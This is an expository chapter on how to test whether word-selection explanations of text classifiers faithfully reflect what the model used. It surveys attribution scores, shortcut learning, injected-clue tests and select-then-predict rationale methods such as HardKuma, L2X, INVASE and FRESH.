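# Testing whether word-selection explanations of text models are faithful

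## Attribution, word selection and faithfulness

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list. It might label a film review "positive" or "negative", or a website comment "toxic" or "not toxic". O'Connor (2025), in *Text Classification*, describes the task as learning a function from a text x to a label y in a finite set. Developers train the program on texts that already have labels, such as beer reviews with their writers' star ratings. The result is usually a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with millions of numbers adjusted during training. It may label new reviews very accurately, but nobody wrote down a rule for telling good reviews from bad, and developers can't find a readable one by inspecting the numbers.

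Word selection is one way to explain a text model's prediction. The explanation marks a few words in the text and presents them as the basis of the prediction. It is faithful if the model did use those words. This is hard to check because anyone who already knew what the model used would not have needed the explanation.

Before a classifier processes a text, software splits the text into tokens, which *Words, Morphemes, and Characters* (Mueller, 2026) defines as the units of input to a language model, usually smaller than words. "Sediment" might be a single token or two, "sed" and "iment". The model turns each token into a list of numbers and computes its output from those lists, so explanations of that output mark words or pieces of words.

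### What an attribution claims

A feature is one piece of the input, such as a pixel of an image or a token of a text. A feature attribution is a claim about which features mattered to a particular output and, often, how much. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe the usual form as dividing credit for the prediction among the features. The model computes a number f(x) from an input x with d features, and the attribution is a list φ = (φ₁, …, φ_d) with one score per feature. For images, people display the list as a heatmap, or saliency map.

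*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) includes this complete review of a beer's appearance, labeled negative: "really cloudy, lots of sediment, washed out yellow color." Suppose a classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.95 on this text and 0.50 on an empty one. The scores below are invented, but they have the form that many methods produce.

| | really | cloudy | lots | of | sediment | washed | out | yellow | color |
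|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded score | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Selection | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scores add up to 0.45, the gap between 0.95 and 0.50. Sarpong and Commey call this property completeness, and only some methods have it. The 0.14 for "cloudy" can be interpreted only relative to what replaces the word, and methods differ on whether that is a blank, a neutral filler or an average over other reviews. It does not predict what would happen if the reviewer had written "clear" instead. Most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference, and these are causal effects only under assumptions that studies rarely state.

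Two methods can therefore give very different scores for the same model and the same text. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a film review in which the token "eastwood" gets the highest score from one common method, a middling score from another and the lowest score from two more. A developer who suspected that the classifier associated particular names with a sentiment could find that suspicion supported or refuted, depending on the method. Similar disagreement appears in a comparison of six methods on four tasks, cited by Sarpong and Commey, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same order. The methods define importance differently, which explains part of the disagreement but does not help the developer decide which ranking to act on.

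The bottom row of the table is a selection, meaning a subset of the words. It can be written as a mask, a list with a one for each word in the subset and a zero for every other word. Here the selection keeps the three highest-scoring words out of nine, so the selection rate, or share of words selected, is one third. Other systems produce the mask directly, with a component that has learned to pick words. Either way, the selection doesn't rank the words, so the reader can no longer see that "cloudy" counted for more than "washed", or that "yellow" had the next highest score. The cut-off also matters, because a small selection may miss words the model used and a large one may hide them among words it didn't use.

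In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) built a model that picks words directly, and called its selections rationales. Their opening example is a beer review with five stars for look, and the rationale is "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". They required a rationale to be short and sufficient, meaning that the model should reach nearly the same prediction from the selected words alone as from the whole text.

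A sufficient selection can leave out words that the model used. If the classifier in the table would call the beer bad from "cloudy" alone, then "cloudy" is a sufficient selection, even though "sediment" also pushed up the prediction on the full text. A sufficient selection can also contain words that the model ignored, because including them does not change the prediction.

How much faithfulness matters depends on how people use the selected words. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) consider a user who disputes a decision by pointing to words the model wrongly ignored, a developer who separates errors where the model used the wrong part of the text from errors where it drew the wrong conclusion from the right part, and someone who does not know the right answer and decides how much to trust the model from which words are highlighted.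 All of them are misled if the model did not rely on the highlighted words.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model did with a given input. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes it in terms of the model's behavior, while *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) refers to the model's "true reasoning process". Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, regardless of what the model did.

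*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of how a network and a doctor can reach the same answer for different reasons. The network learns to detect cancer from X-rays taken at a general hospital and a specialized cancer center. Far more of the center's patients have cancer, and the center adds a small timestamp to the top-left corner of its images, so a network can do well by detecting the timestamp. When the doctor diagnoses cancer from a tumor in one of the center's images and the network gives the same answer from the timestamp, their agreement is no evidence that they relied on the same thing.

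If a network relies on the corner of the image to detect a tumor, a faithful heatmap highlights that corner. The result looks absurd, which is useful because it alerts the hospital that it should not trust the network. A heatmap that highlights the tumor instead is plausible but false, and it raises the doctor's confidence for no good reason because she concludes that the network uses the same evidence she would. Jacovi and Goldberg make the same point about a judge who sees a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of it. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. A 2026 review, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, warns that clinicians may infer a mechanism where there is none, particularly when a heatmap fits their intuition.

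The timestamp is hypothetical, but real hospitals leave traces of this kind. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, worked with chest X-rays from several hospital systems. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 34.2% of the images were positive for pneumonia; at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) the figure was 1.2%. A network that they trained to recognize the source of an image was right for more than 99.9% of the images from either place, partly by means of a metal marker that technicians lay on the patient. A rule that knew only the hospital, and ignored the image altogether, reached an AUC of 0.861 for pneumonia. (The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.)

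This shows that the shortcut was available. To test whether networks use it, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When pneumonia was equally common at both, the network scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from a third system, in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the score rose to 0.899 on new images from those two hospitals and fell to 0.641 on the Indiana images. That is hard to explain unless the network had learned to use the hospital as a clue.

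*Mask of Truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2025) examined the question by blacking out parts of chest X-rays. Networks trained on full images did better on images without the lungs than on images with only the lungs, for all five conditions in the study. Part of this difference may have a legitimate explanation, since signs of disease such as fluid around the lungs can extend past the outline of the mask. But networks trained and tested on images with a rectangle covering the lungs blacked out still scored 0.74 for pneumonia, against 0.60 for a prediction from birth year, sex and type of view. A heatmap centered on the lungs would look reassuring for any of these models despite these results.

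Researchers often grade explanations by comparing them with what people mark. Lei and colleagues used about 1,000 beer reviews in which annotators had marked which aspect of the beer each sentence describes. When their model selected 14% of the words to explain the rating for appearance, 96% of those words were in sentences about appearance. This is good evidence that the selections fall where a human reader would look, but much weaker evidence about what a classifier relies on. Ratings for different aspects of a beer are correlated (63.5% on average in this dataset), so a classifier could predict the appearance rating partly from words about smell. A faithful selection from such a classifier would include those words, and would therefore score worse on this test than an unfaithful one that kept to the sentences about appearance.

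Asking people to rate the explanations directly does not help test faithfulness. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) write in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* that such studies mostly capture what looks reasonable and appealing to the raters, who also tend to disagree with one another. The underlying reason, according to Jacovi and Goldberg, is that people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need it.

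If people do their work better with an explanation than without it, that doesn't show the explanation is faithful. A system could highlight random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

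Plausibility still matters, because an explanation that no one can follow is of little use. Agreement with human highlights is a fair measure of whether readers will find an explanation natural. But plausibility can conflict with faithfulness. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, compared three kinds of highlights. The kind that links pairs of phrases did best on most measures, but it showed a trade-off between agreement with human annotators and one standard measure of faithfulness.

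### Why a test needs a known answer

Measuring faithfulness requires comparing the explanation with what the model used, which nobody knows for a model trained on ordinary data. Zhou and colleagues point out that a developer who already suspects the model relies on the timestamp hardly needs an attribution method, because they can compare its predictions on the same images with and without the timestamp. Attribution methods are meant to find artifacts that no one has thought of, and an evaluator cannot list those in advance as the correct answers.

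In the X-ray study, for example, a network separated Mount Sinai's inpatient images from its emergency department images without an error in 6,254 test images. Zech and colleagues learned only later, by looking through the images, that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's files had inverted colors, with air showing white. A list of suspicious features drawn up beforehand would probably have left this out.

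Text classifiers can learn shortcuts too. Earlier studies, which Bastings and colleagues cite, found that sentiment classifiers built on the language model BERT largely ignore the rest of a film review when it contains a phrase like "3 out of 10". A person marking the important words in the same review might well choose the adjectives. An explanation that did the same would match the person's choices perfectly but misidentify the words the classifier used. High accuracy on new reviews does not expose the shortcut if those reviews also contain ratings.

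Because the correct explanation is unknown, researchers have used indirect tests, most commonly deleting the marked words and measuring how much the prediction changes. Sun notes that each test rests on its own assumptions, so their conclusions can differ. Shanklin and colleagues show that three well-known tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. There is no way to tell from ordinary data which ranking is right.

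Models that first select some words and then classify from those words alone do not fully escape the difficulty. Jacovi and Goldberg observe in their paper on social attribution that the literature accepts these selections as faithful because the rest of the text provably never reached the part of the model that makes the prediction. That guarantee covers only the words left out, and does not establish which of the selected words mattered or how.

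A tester can instead decide before training what the model will have to rely on. For example, the tester can add a timestamp to X-rays, or particular words to reviews, and tie the addition to the label so that nothing else in the input could explain a high score. If a model trained on those data scores high, it must have used the addition, and an attribution that points elsewhere is wrong, however sensible it looks. Zhou et al. and Bastings et al. both built such tests in 2021. They altered only part of their real data, so the known clue sits among ordinary sentences, as a real shortcut would.

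## How selection methods choose their words

Selection methods choose words in two ways. Some score every word and keep the highest-scoring ones. Others train a selector, a network that outputs a mask over the words, together with a predictor that receives only the words the mask keeps. Scoring explains a model that received the whole text. A selector is usually part of the model it explains, which allows stronger claims about the words it leaves out.

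### Cutting off a ranking

Top-k selection sorts the words by score and keeps the k highest. It works with any method that produces graded scores, and k can be a number of words or a share of the text. With k = 3, the invented scores for the cloudy beer gave "cloudy", "sediment" and "washed".

Scattered words are hard to read, so Jain, Pinter and colleagues also tried keeping the run of k consecutive words with the highest total score in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020). For the beer review, this rule keeps "sediment, washed out", with a total of 0.23, and drops "cloudy", the highest-scoring word. In their experiments, scattered words were slightly better for predicting the label, but people found consecutive words easier to read.

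Researchers must choose k, the amount of each text to keep. When people had marked the important passages, Jain and colleagues set k to the average length of those passages, which was 10% of the text for abstracts of medical trials and 30% for film reviews. For the other datasets, they used 20%. A fixed percentage assumes that the evidence is equally dense in every text. They therefore also tried one budget for the whole dataset, which allowed them to keep a larger share of some texts than others, but this made little difference.

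Top-k selection guarantees only that the explanation has k words. It does not check whether the model would give the same answer from those words alone.

### Training a selector with a predictor

Jacovi and Goldberg write the select-then-predict model as two functions, one inside the other:

m(x) = predictor(selector(x) ⊙ x)

The selector takes the text x and returns a mask of zeros and ones. Entry-by-entry multiplication, written ⊙, applies the mask to the lists of numbers that represent the words. A word's list stays the same where the mask has a one and becomes all zeros where it has a zero. The predictor computes the label from what remains.

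The training data contain texts and labels but no marked words, so the selector has to learn from the predictor's success. The usual objective is to maximize

E[ log p(y | z ⊙ x) − λ|z| ]

Here z is a mask drawn at random from the selector's probabilities, p(y | z ⊙ x) is the probability the predictor gives to the correct label y, |z| is the number of selected words, and λ is the penalty per selected word. E is the average over training texts and masks. Without the penalty, the selector could keep every word, which would make the system an ordinary classifier.

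In this invented example, a review with a negative rating for appearance contains the sentence "murky brown but smells great". The selector gives the five words selection probabilities of 0.8, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and decides independently whether to select each word. The mask (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) therefore has a probability of 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 27%. The predictor receives "murky" and four blanks, and gives "negative" a probability of 0.90. The mask's score is the logarithm of 0.90, which is −0.105, minus a penalty of 0.05 for the one selected word, giving −0.155. The table compares this mask with some others.

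| Words kept | Probability of "negative" | Score at λ = 0.01 | Score at λ = 0.05 | Score at λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| murky | 0.90 | −0.115 | −0.155 | −0.705 |
| murky brown | 0.92 | −0.103 | −0.183 | −1.283 |
| great | 0.20 | −1.619 | −1.659 | −2.209 |
| all five | 0.93 | −0.123 | −0.323 | −3.073 |

At λ = 0.05, keeping only "murky" scores best. At 0.01, it is better to keep "brown" as well, and at 0.6 the best policy is to keep no words and guess. The user sets λ, the penalty for each word kept, but learns only after training how many words the selector keeps at that penalty.

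Lei and colleagues, who called the selector a generator and the predictor an encoder, used a variant of this objective. Their labels were ratings, so they minimized the squared error of the predicted rating. They also added a penalty for each switch between selected and unselected words, which favors phrases over isolated words.

### Making a yes-or-no choice trainable

Neural networks are trained with gradients, which measure how the objective would change if each number in the network changed slightly. Training adjusts the numbers in the direction that improves the objective. A mask of zeros and ones prevents the gradient from guiding word selection. If the selection probability of "murky" rises from 0.800 to 0.801, the drawn mask almost always stays the same, so the score does not change and the gradient is zero.

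The average score over all possible masks does change smoothly with the probabilities, but a text of n words has 2ⁿ masks. The invented sentence has 32, and a beer review of average length (145 words) has about 4 × 10⁴³, which is too many to score. Five designs from 2016 to 2020 avoid this problem in different ways, and much of the later work starts from one of them.

Lei and colleagues sampled a few masks and learned from how well they did. Their method follows REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning algorithm from 1992, and rests on one identity. The gradient of a probability p equals p times the gradient of log p, and therefore

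gradient of E[cost] = E[ cost × gradient of log p(z | x) ]

The right-hand side is an average over masks that the selector itself would draw, so a few draws give an estimate. Training makes masks with low loss more likely relative to those with high loss. The estimate is correct on average but noisy, because each mask gets a single loss for all its words. If a mask that keeps "murky" and "great" has a low loss, the update favors keeping both words, even if only "murky" helped.

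To measure how much this noise matters, Jain and colleagues trained a version of the model five times on sentences from film reviews, changing only the random seed. Its F1 score for predicting the label, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.49 to 0.83. They also had to search over the two penalty weights, and in many of the 20 trials the selector kept either the whole text or none of it.

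Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, replaced the coin flip for each word with a draw that can land on exactly 0, exactly 1 or anywhere in between. The procedure starts with a random number u between 0 and 1 and reshapes it using two parameters, a and b, which the selector computes for each word:

k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a)

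(This k is a value between 0 and 1, unrelated to the k of top-k.) The procedure then stretches k to a wider range, such as −0.1 to 1.1, and sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. With a = b = 0.5, a draw of u = 0.1 ends at 0, u = 0.5 ends at 0.575, and u = 0.9 ends at 1. All the randomness comes from u, which does not depend on the network. For a given u, the mask value changes smoothly with a and b unless it has hit 0 or 1, so ordinary gradients can pass through it. The distribution is called HardKuma, after the Kumaraswamy distribution, which supplies the formula.

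HardKuma also allows the expected number of selected words to be computed exactly, so the user can set a selection rate and training adjusts λ until the average selection meets it. When the selector kept 7% of the words to explain the rating for a beer's palate, 89.8% of the kept words were in sentences that annotators had assigned to that aspect, compared with 80.5% for a reimplementation of the 2016 model. The drawback is that some values between 0 and 1 remain after training. A word may reach the predictor at 0.4 of its full strength, but Bastings and colleagues count every word with a nonzero value as selected, so a reader of the highlights cannot tell it from a word at full strength.

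L2X, short for "learning to explain", begins with a classifier that already exists. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, look for the k words that are most informative about that classifier's output Y. Their measure is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the selected words X_S reduces uncertainty about Y. It works out to

I(X_S; Y) = E[ log P(Y | X_S) ] + constant

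The constant does not depend on the selection, so maximizing mutual information amounts to maximizing the log-probability of the output given the selected words. This is the same objective as before, but with a hard limit of k words instead of the penalty and the classifier's output instead of the true label. The existing classifier was trained only on whole texts and does not provide P(Y | X_S), so L2X trains a second network to estimate it. The estimate gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the bound is exact if the estimate is correct.

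There are about 10¹⁷ ways to choose ten words from a review of 231 words, the average length in the film-review data that Chen and colleagues used. During training, L2X replaces this choice with k soft picks. Each pick adds random noise to the words' scores and spreads a total weight of 1 over the words, with a setting that puts nearly all of it on a single word. A word's mask value is the largest weight it received in any pick. This method, the Gumbel-softmax trick, is smooth, so gradients can pass through it. After training, L2X drops the random picks and keeps the k words with the highest scores. It is therefore also a top-k method, with scores from a network trained for this purpose.

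The original classifier gave the same label to the ten selected words of a film review as to the full text more than 90% of the time. L2X is also fast, because each explanation takes one pass through the selector, while some ranking methods run the original model thousands of times per text. But in normal use the original classifier still uses every word, and only the second network works from the selection alone.

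With a fixed k, the selector picks the same number of words from every text. Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar (2019), in *INVASE*, let the number vary between inputs. Their selector makes a separate yes-or-no draw for each feature, and a penalty λ limits the total. They train it by trial and error, as in the 2016 model, but add a third network, the baseline, that sees the full input. Training then rates a mask by the gap between the predictor's score and the baseline's. In the invented example, the predictor scores −0.105 before the penalty with "murky" alone. A baseline that gave "negative" a probability of 0.93 would score −0.073, so the gap would be only 0.032. Subtracting the baseline's score removes the part that reflects how easy the text is, which reduces the noise. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, point out that this subtraction does not change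 the objective for the selector or the predictor.

INVASE remains sensitive to λ, the penalty on selecting words. In *Toward Causal-Aware RL*, Sun (2022) reports that in the original experiments a large λ always produced a selector that picks nothing. Sun proposes starting training with λ at zero and raising it gradually.

Jain and colleagues avoided the gradient problem by training the parts separately. Their system, FRESH, first trains an ordinary classifier on full texts and uses it only to score the words. A cut-off on the scores determines which words are selected. FRESH then trains a second classifier on only the selected words, and this classifier makes all the predictions. The scores do not have to be faithful to the first classifier, because the selected words explain the second classifier's predictions and are its only input.

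FRESH has no penalty weights to search over, and its results varied less between random seeds. Its best versions lost little accuracy on some tasks and a fair amount on others. On film reviews, the F1 score was 0.94 with 30% of the text and 0.95 with all of it. On single sentences, it was 0.81 with 20% of the text and 0.90 with all of it. The 2016 model's best scores on the same data were 0.87 and 0.74, and it beat FRESH on only one of the five datasets, by 0.01.

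The same study asked people to judge the sentiment of film reviews from extracts. They were right 92% of the time with unbroken passages chosen by FRESH, and 84% of the time with unbroken passages chosen at random. Long reviews are so repetitive that a selection can be sufficient without being well chosen.

| Method | What the user sets | What holds by construction | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
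| Top-k cut of a ranking | k and a scoring method | The length | No check that the words suffice |
| Lei and colleagues | Two penalty weights | The predictor gets only selected words | Noisy training and a search over the weights |
| HardKuma (Bastings and colleagues) | A target selection rate | Words with a mask value of zero do not reach the predictor | Some words count only in part |
| L2X (Chen and colleagues) | k | The length; the second network gets only selected words | The original classifier still reads everything |
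| INVASE (Yoon and colleagues) | A price per feature | The predictor gets only selected features | Three networks, and a risk of empty selections |
| FRESH (Jain and colleagues) | k and a scoring method | The final classifier learns and predicts from selected words only | Separate training stages and some lost accuracy |

The guarantees in the third column cover only the predictor's input. In all of these designs, an earlier step reads the whole text, so an unselected word can still influence the prediction by changing which words are selected. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that FRESH does not readily show why it selects a particular passage or how the final classifier uses it. When the selector and predictor are trained together, the choice of words can itself encode the label. Jethani and colleagues designed REAL-X to prevent this.

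### Pretrained language models as selectors

Researchers first built most of these methods with small networks. In *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, Yuan and Yu (2025) found that the methods picked worse words with pretrained language models such as BERT, even though these models have already learned from large amounts of general text. Yuan and Yu compared the words selected for a beer's aroma with those that annotators had marked. The 2016 design reached an F1 score of 41.8 out of 100 with a GRU, a small network that reads a text word by word, and only 32.0 with BERT. Three later designs also did worse with BERT.

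Some of the selections were close to meaningless. In 48% of the test texts, the BERT version predicted the right label from a selection that overlapped with the annotators' words by at most 20% and was at least 30% punctuation, prepositions, articles and the like.

Yuan and Yu blame the way these models represent words. In each layer of BERT, every token takes in information from all the others. By the last of the twelve layers, the lists of numbers representing a text's tokens have become very similar, and the selector has to use each token's list to decide whether to select it. Yuan and Yu measured this by adding up how much the tokens of a text differ in each dimension. The total was much smaller in the final layer than in earlier ones, both in BERT and in two related models.

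A method called PLMR splits one pretrained model in two. The first seven layers of BERT choose the words, while the tokens are still easy to tell apart, and the other five make the prediction. The selector discards tokens in two stages, so that irrelevant ones are less likely to blend into the rest. During training, the predictor also receives the full text. With 10% of the words selected, PLMR reached an F1 score of 64.0 for aroma, compared with 49.1 for the best earlier method using BERT.

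Splitting a model this way keeps unselected words out of the prediction only if the predictor receives the selected words themselves, which is how Yuan and Yu define its input. If a program instead passed on the selected tokens' lists of numbers from the seventh layer, those lists would already contain information from the rest of the text, so the hidden words could still affect the prediction.

### Replacing the mutual-information objective

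Huang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution Matching for Rationalization*, objected that rewarding words only for predicting the label neglects how the selection relates to the full text. They trained their model to make the two similar in both internal features and predictions. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Free from MMI*, go further and remove mutual information from the selector's objective entirely.

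Their argument is about diminishing returns. Consider "The food is very delicious, and I like it very much." Either half is enough to show that the review is positive. Once the selector has found one half, R₁, the other half, R₂, adds only

I(Y; R₂ | R₁) = I(Y; R₁, R₂) − I(Y; R₁)

which is less than R₂ would be worth alone whenever the two halves overlap in what they reveal. The gradient toward the missing half is then weak. In the invented beer sentence, adding "brown" to "murky" raised the log-probability by just 0.022. The argument does not hold for words that matter only in combination. Chen and colleagues tested L2X on artificial data of that sort, where neither of two features reveals anything about the label until both are known.

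To see whether the effect occurs in real data, Liu and colleagues took passages that annotators had marked in beer reviews and replaced some of the words with random words from elsewhere in the same review. A trained predictor's error fell as the share of original words rose, but more slowly above 60%.

Their alternative, N2R, trains the selector to maximize the norm, or length, of the vector that the predictor's encoder computes from the selected words. In a trained network, the norm is large for inputs that match the patterns it has learned and close to zero for noise. The predictor still trains on the labels. With a GRU, the F1 score against human annotations rose from 66.5 to 72.7 for beer appearance and from 35.6 to 39.8 for hotel cleanliness. With BERT, it rose from 32.0 to 57.6 for beer aroma. Combining N2R with the older objective improved the GRU results further, to 75.2 for appearance.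 The older objective gives the stronger signal early in training, when the selector has found few of the right words.

All these gains are increases in agreement with annotators. Liu and colleagues say they aim to find the words in the data that go with a label, rather than to explain a particular model's output. Missing half of the evidence is a defect for that aim, but not necessarily for faithfulness. If a predictor received only "The food is very delicious" and called the review positive, a selection that leaves out the other half accurately shows the text the predictor received.

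## What changes when the features are words and not pixels

According to *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), researchers first developed gradient-based attribution systematically for image classifiers and later adapted it to text. Several well-known tests of attributions also began with images. These tests need changes to work on words, and further changes to work on word selections.

A saliency map gives every pixel a score. A tester who has put a watermark into an image can therefore ask how much of the total score falls on it. Zhou and colleagues measure this with the attribution share, which they write as Attr%. For a set F of features, with sᵢ as the score of feature i and D as the number of features, it is

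Attr%(F) = Σ_{i in F} |sᵢ| / Σ_{i=1…D} |sᵢ|

If F contains everything the model used, the share should be close to 100%. A map with random scores would give F a share equal to its size, so a region covering 40% of the image would get about 40%.

The invented scores for the cloudy beer show how this differs from judging a selection. Suppose a tester had injected the word "cloudy" and the classifier relied on nothing else. A selection of one word would be exactly right, because "cloudy" ranks first. But "cloudy" has only 30% of the total absolute score in that review, 0.14 out of 0.47.

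A selection gives each word a score of one or zero, so the formula gives the fraction of selected words that belong to F. If ten words were injected, a selection containing only one of them would get 100%. Zhou and colleagues therefore score selections by precision and recall, which account for both wrong and missing words.

Small scores add up even more in images. A 224 by 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels. If a watermark covers 5% of the photograph and each of its pixels scores ten times as much as a pixel elsewhere, the watermark's share of the total score is about 34%. A viewer would still see the watermark at once on a map of these scores, so a low share does not always mean the map would fail in use.

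### Turning a word into one score

A color pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue. To get one gradient score per pixel, Zhou and colleagues added up the absolute values for the three colors. In their text experiments, each word is a list of 200 numbers. *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results* (2021) points out that pixel scores directly show which part of an image supports a class, while the individual numbers in a word's list need not mean anything.

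A word is discrete, so "cloudy" can't be made slightly larger. As *Locally Aggregated Feature Attribution on Natural Language Model Understanding* (2022) explains, a gradient can be taken only with respect to the list of numbers that represents the word, and it gives a separate value for each number. That paper sums the squares of these values to get one score. Bastings and colleagues found other methods in the literature, including the average, the average absolute value, the length of the gradient vector (the square root of the summed squares) and the dot product of the gradient with the word's own list. This invented example uses lists of three numbers.

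| | Word's list | Gradient | Average | Average absolute value | Length | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cloudy | 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 | 0.6, −0.5, 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| lots | 0.5, 0.3, 0.7 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

The model is much more sensitive to changes in "cloudy" than in "lots", and the average absolute value and the length both rank "cloudy" first. But the average and the dot product rank "lots" first, because the positive and negative values for "cloudy" nearly cancel. The dot product is still useful because its sign can show whether a word counted for or against the label. Bastings and colleagues found that the choice among these scores can decide whether a method finds an injected word.

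BERT may split a word into pieces. Jain and colleagues scored the whole word by adding up the attention weights of its pieces, which favors words with many pieces. They also warn that a heatmap of scores computed deeper in a network is misleading, because by then each word's list of numbers also reflects the other words.

### Removing and locating words

Removing part of an input to see how the prediction changes is easier with images than with text. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017) replaces a region with a constant color, random noise or a blurred copy. The blurred copy still looks like a photograph, perhaps one slightly out of focus.

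Text has no equivalent of blurring, and deleting a word can leave a sentence ungrammatical. Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, give the example of "It's a masterpiece.", which becomes "It's a ." without its last word. They imagine a sentiment classifier that labels ungrammatical sentences negative. Deleting almost any word from a positive review would change the classifier's prediction, while deleting a word from a negative review would not. The resulting scores would reflect the classifier's sensitivity to grammar, not which words it used to judge sentiment.

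Harbecke and Alt's alternative fills the gap with likely words from a language model and averages the classifier's predictions. In "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", the likely replacements for the first word included "warm" and "beautiful". With either of these, the classifier's probability for "negative" fell below 0.1%. The method therefore gave "forced" a high score, while the other methods they tried did not. But "beautiful" adds praise as well as removing criticism. The score compares "forced" with words a writer might have used instead, rather than with no information.

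Deleting a word also shifts every later word one position earlier. Replacing the word with a placeholder keeps the positions unchanged, but ordinary texts contain few placeholders, if any. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) compares five ways of removing words, each of which can produce an input unlike the model's training texts.

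For images, testers usually remove whole patches because neighboring pixels tend to be similar. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) adapts this to text by removing short runs of words. With runs of two, the score for "washed" in the beer review is the average of the effects of removing "sediment washed" and removing "washed out", so it includes part of what "sediment" and "out" contribute.

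Text has an advantage when the tester wants to know exactly where the right answer is. In one of the image tests by Zhou and colleagues, the watermark can appear anywhere inside a fixed rectangle. Its effective region, meaning the set of input positions that the injection can change, is the whole rectangle, even though many of those pixels are untouched in any one photograph.

Bastings and colleagues used film-review sentences that average 20 tokens and full reviews about ten times as long. Because a single injected token occupies only one position, a random ranking would put it first about 5% of the time in the sentences and 0.5% of the time in the full reviews. A method that ranks it first in nearly every text is very unlikely to be succeeding by chance.

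Medical researchers calculate a measure much like the attribution share, but they take their regions from image annotations. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) reports the fraction of a map's total score that falls outside the annotated area, and describes overlap with annotated areas as a measure of plausibility.

### How people read maps and selections

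People often judge a saliency map by whether it looks clean. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) write that visual appeal often guided the design of saliency methods. They found that some maps depended on neither the model nor its training data. They compare these maps to the output of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without any training. The outlines look sensible because people also look for objects.

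Zhou and colleagues raise a similar objection to SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of an image. Its designers presented it as an improvement because its maps are less noisy and easier to read, but a smooth map is wrong if the network responds to scattered pixels.

Selected words look like reasons rather than an outline of something, and readers make assumptions about how the model used them. Jacovi and Goldberg describe two such assumptions. A reader may think that the model summarized the text and then decided from the summary, or that it decided first and then picked words to justify the decision. The same words fit both assumptions, but they are the basis of the decision only under the first.

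Graded colors over text cause other misreadings. According to *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022), people often interpret a high score causally, expecting that changing that word would affect the prediction more than changing a low-scoring one. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues found in a user study that the coloring of neighboring words also affects how important people think a word is (*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, 2023). A reader can therefore get a false impression even from faithful scores.

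### What a bottleneck guarantees

A separate calculation normally produces a saliency map after the network has classified the whole image. An error in that calculation does not change the prediction, so the network's performance would not reveal it.

In a select-then-predict model, the selection is a step toward the prediction, because the predictor receives only the masked text. If two texts x and x′ have the same words wherever the mask z has a one, then

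predictor(z ⊙ x) = predictor(z ⊙ x′)

This bottleneck guarantee follows from the design and holds however complicated the predictor is, which is why Jain and colleagues describe their models as faithful by construction. Saliency maps offer no comparable guarantee about the pixels they don't highlight.

The equation keeps the mask z fixed, but the selector computes z from the whole text. Suppose the selector keeps only "murky" from "murky brown but smells great", and the predictor answers "negative". If someone changes "great" to "awful", the selector may keep "brown" instead, and the predictor may then answer differently. If so, the system's answer depended on "great", even though the predictor never received that word and the user was never shown it. It would therefore be wrong to say that the model ignored "great".

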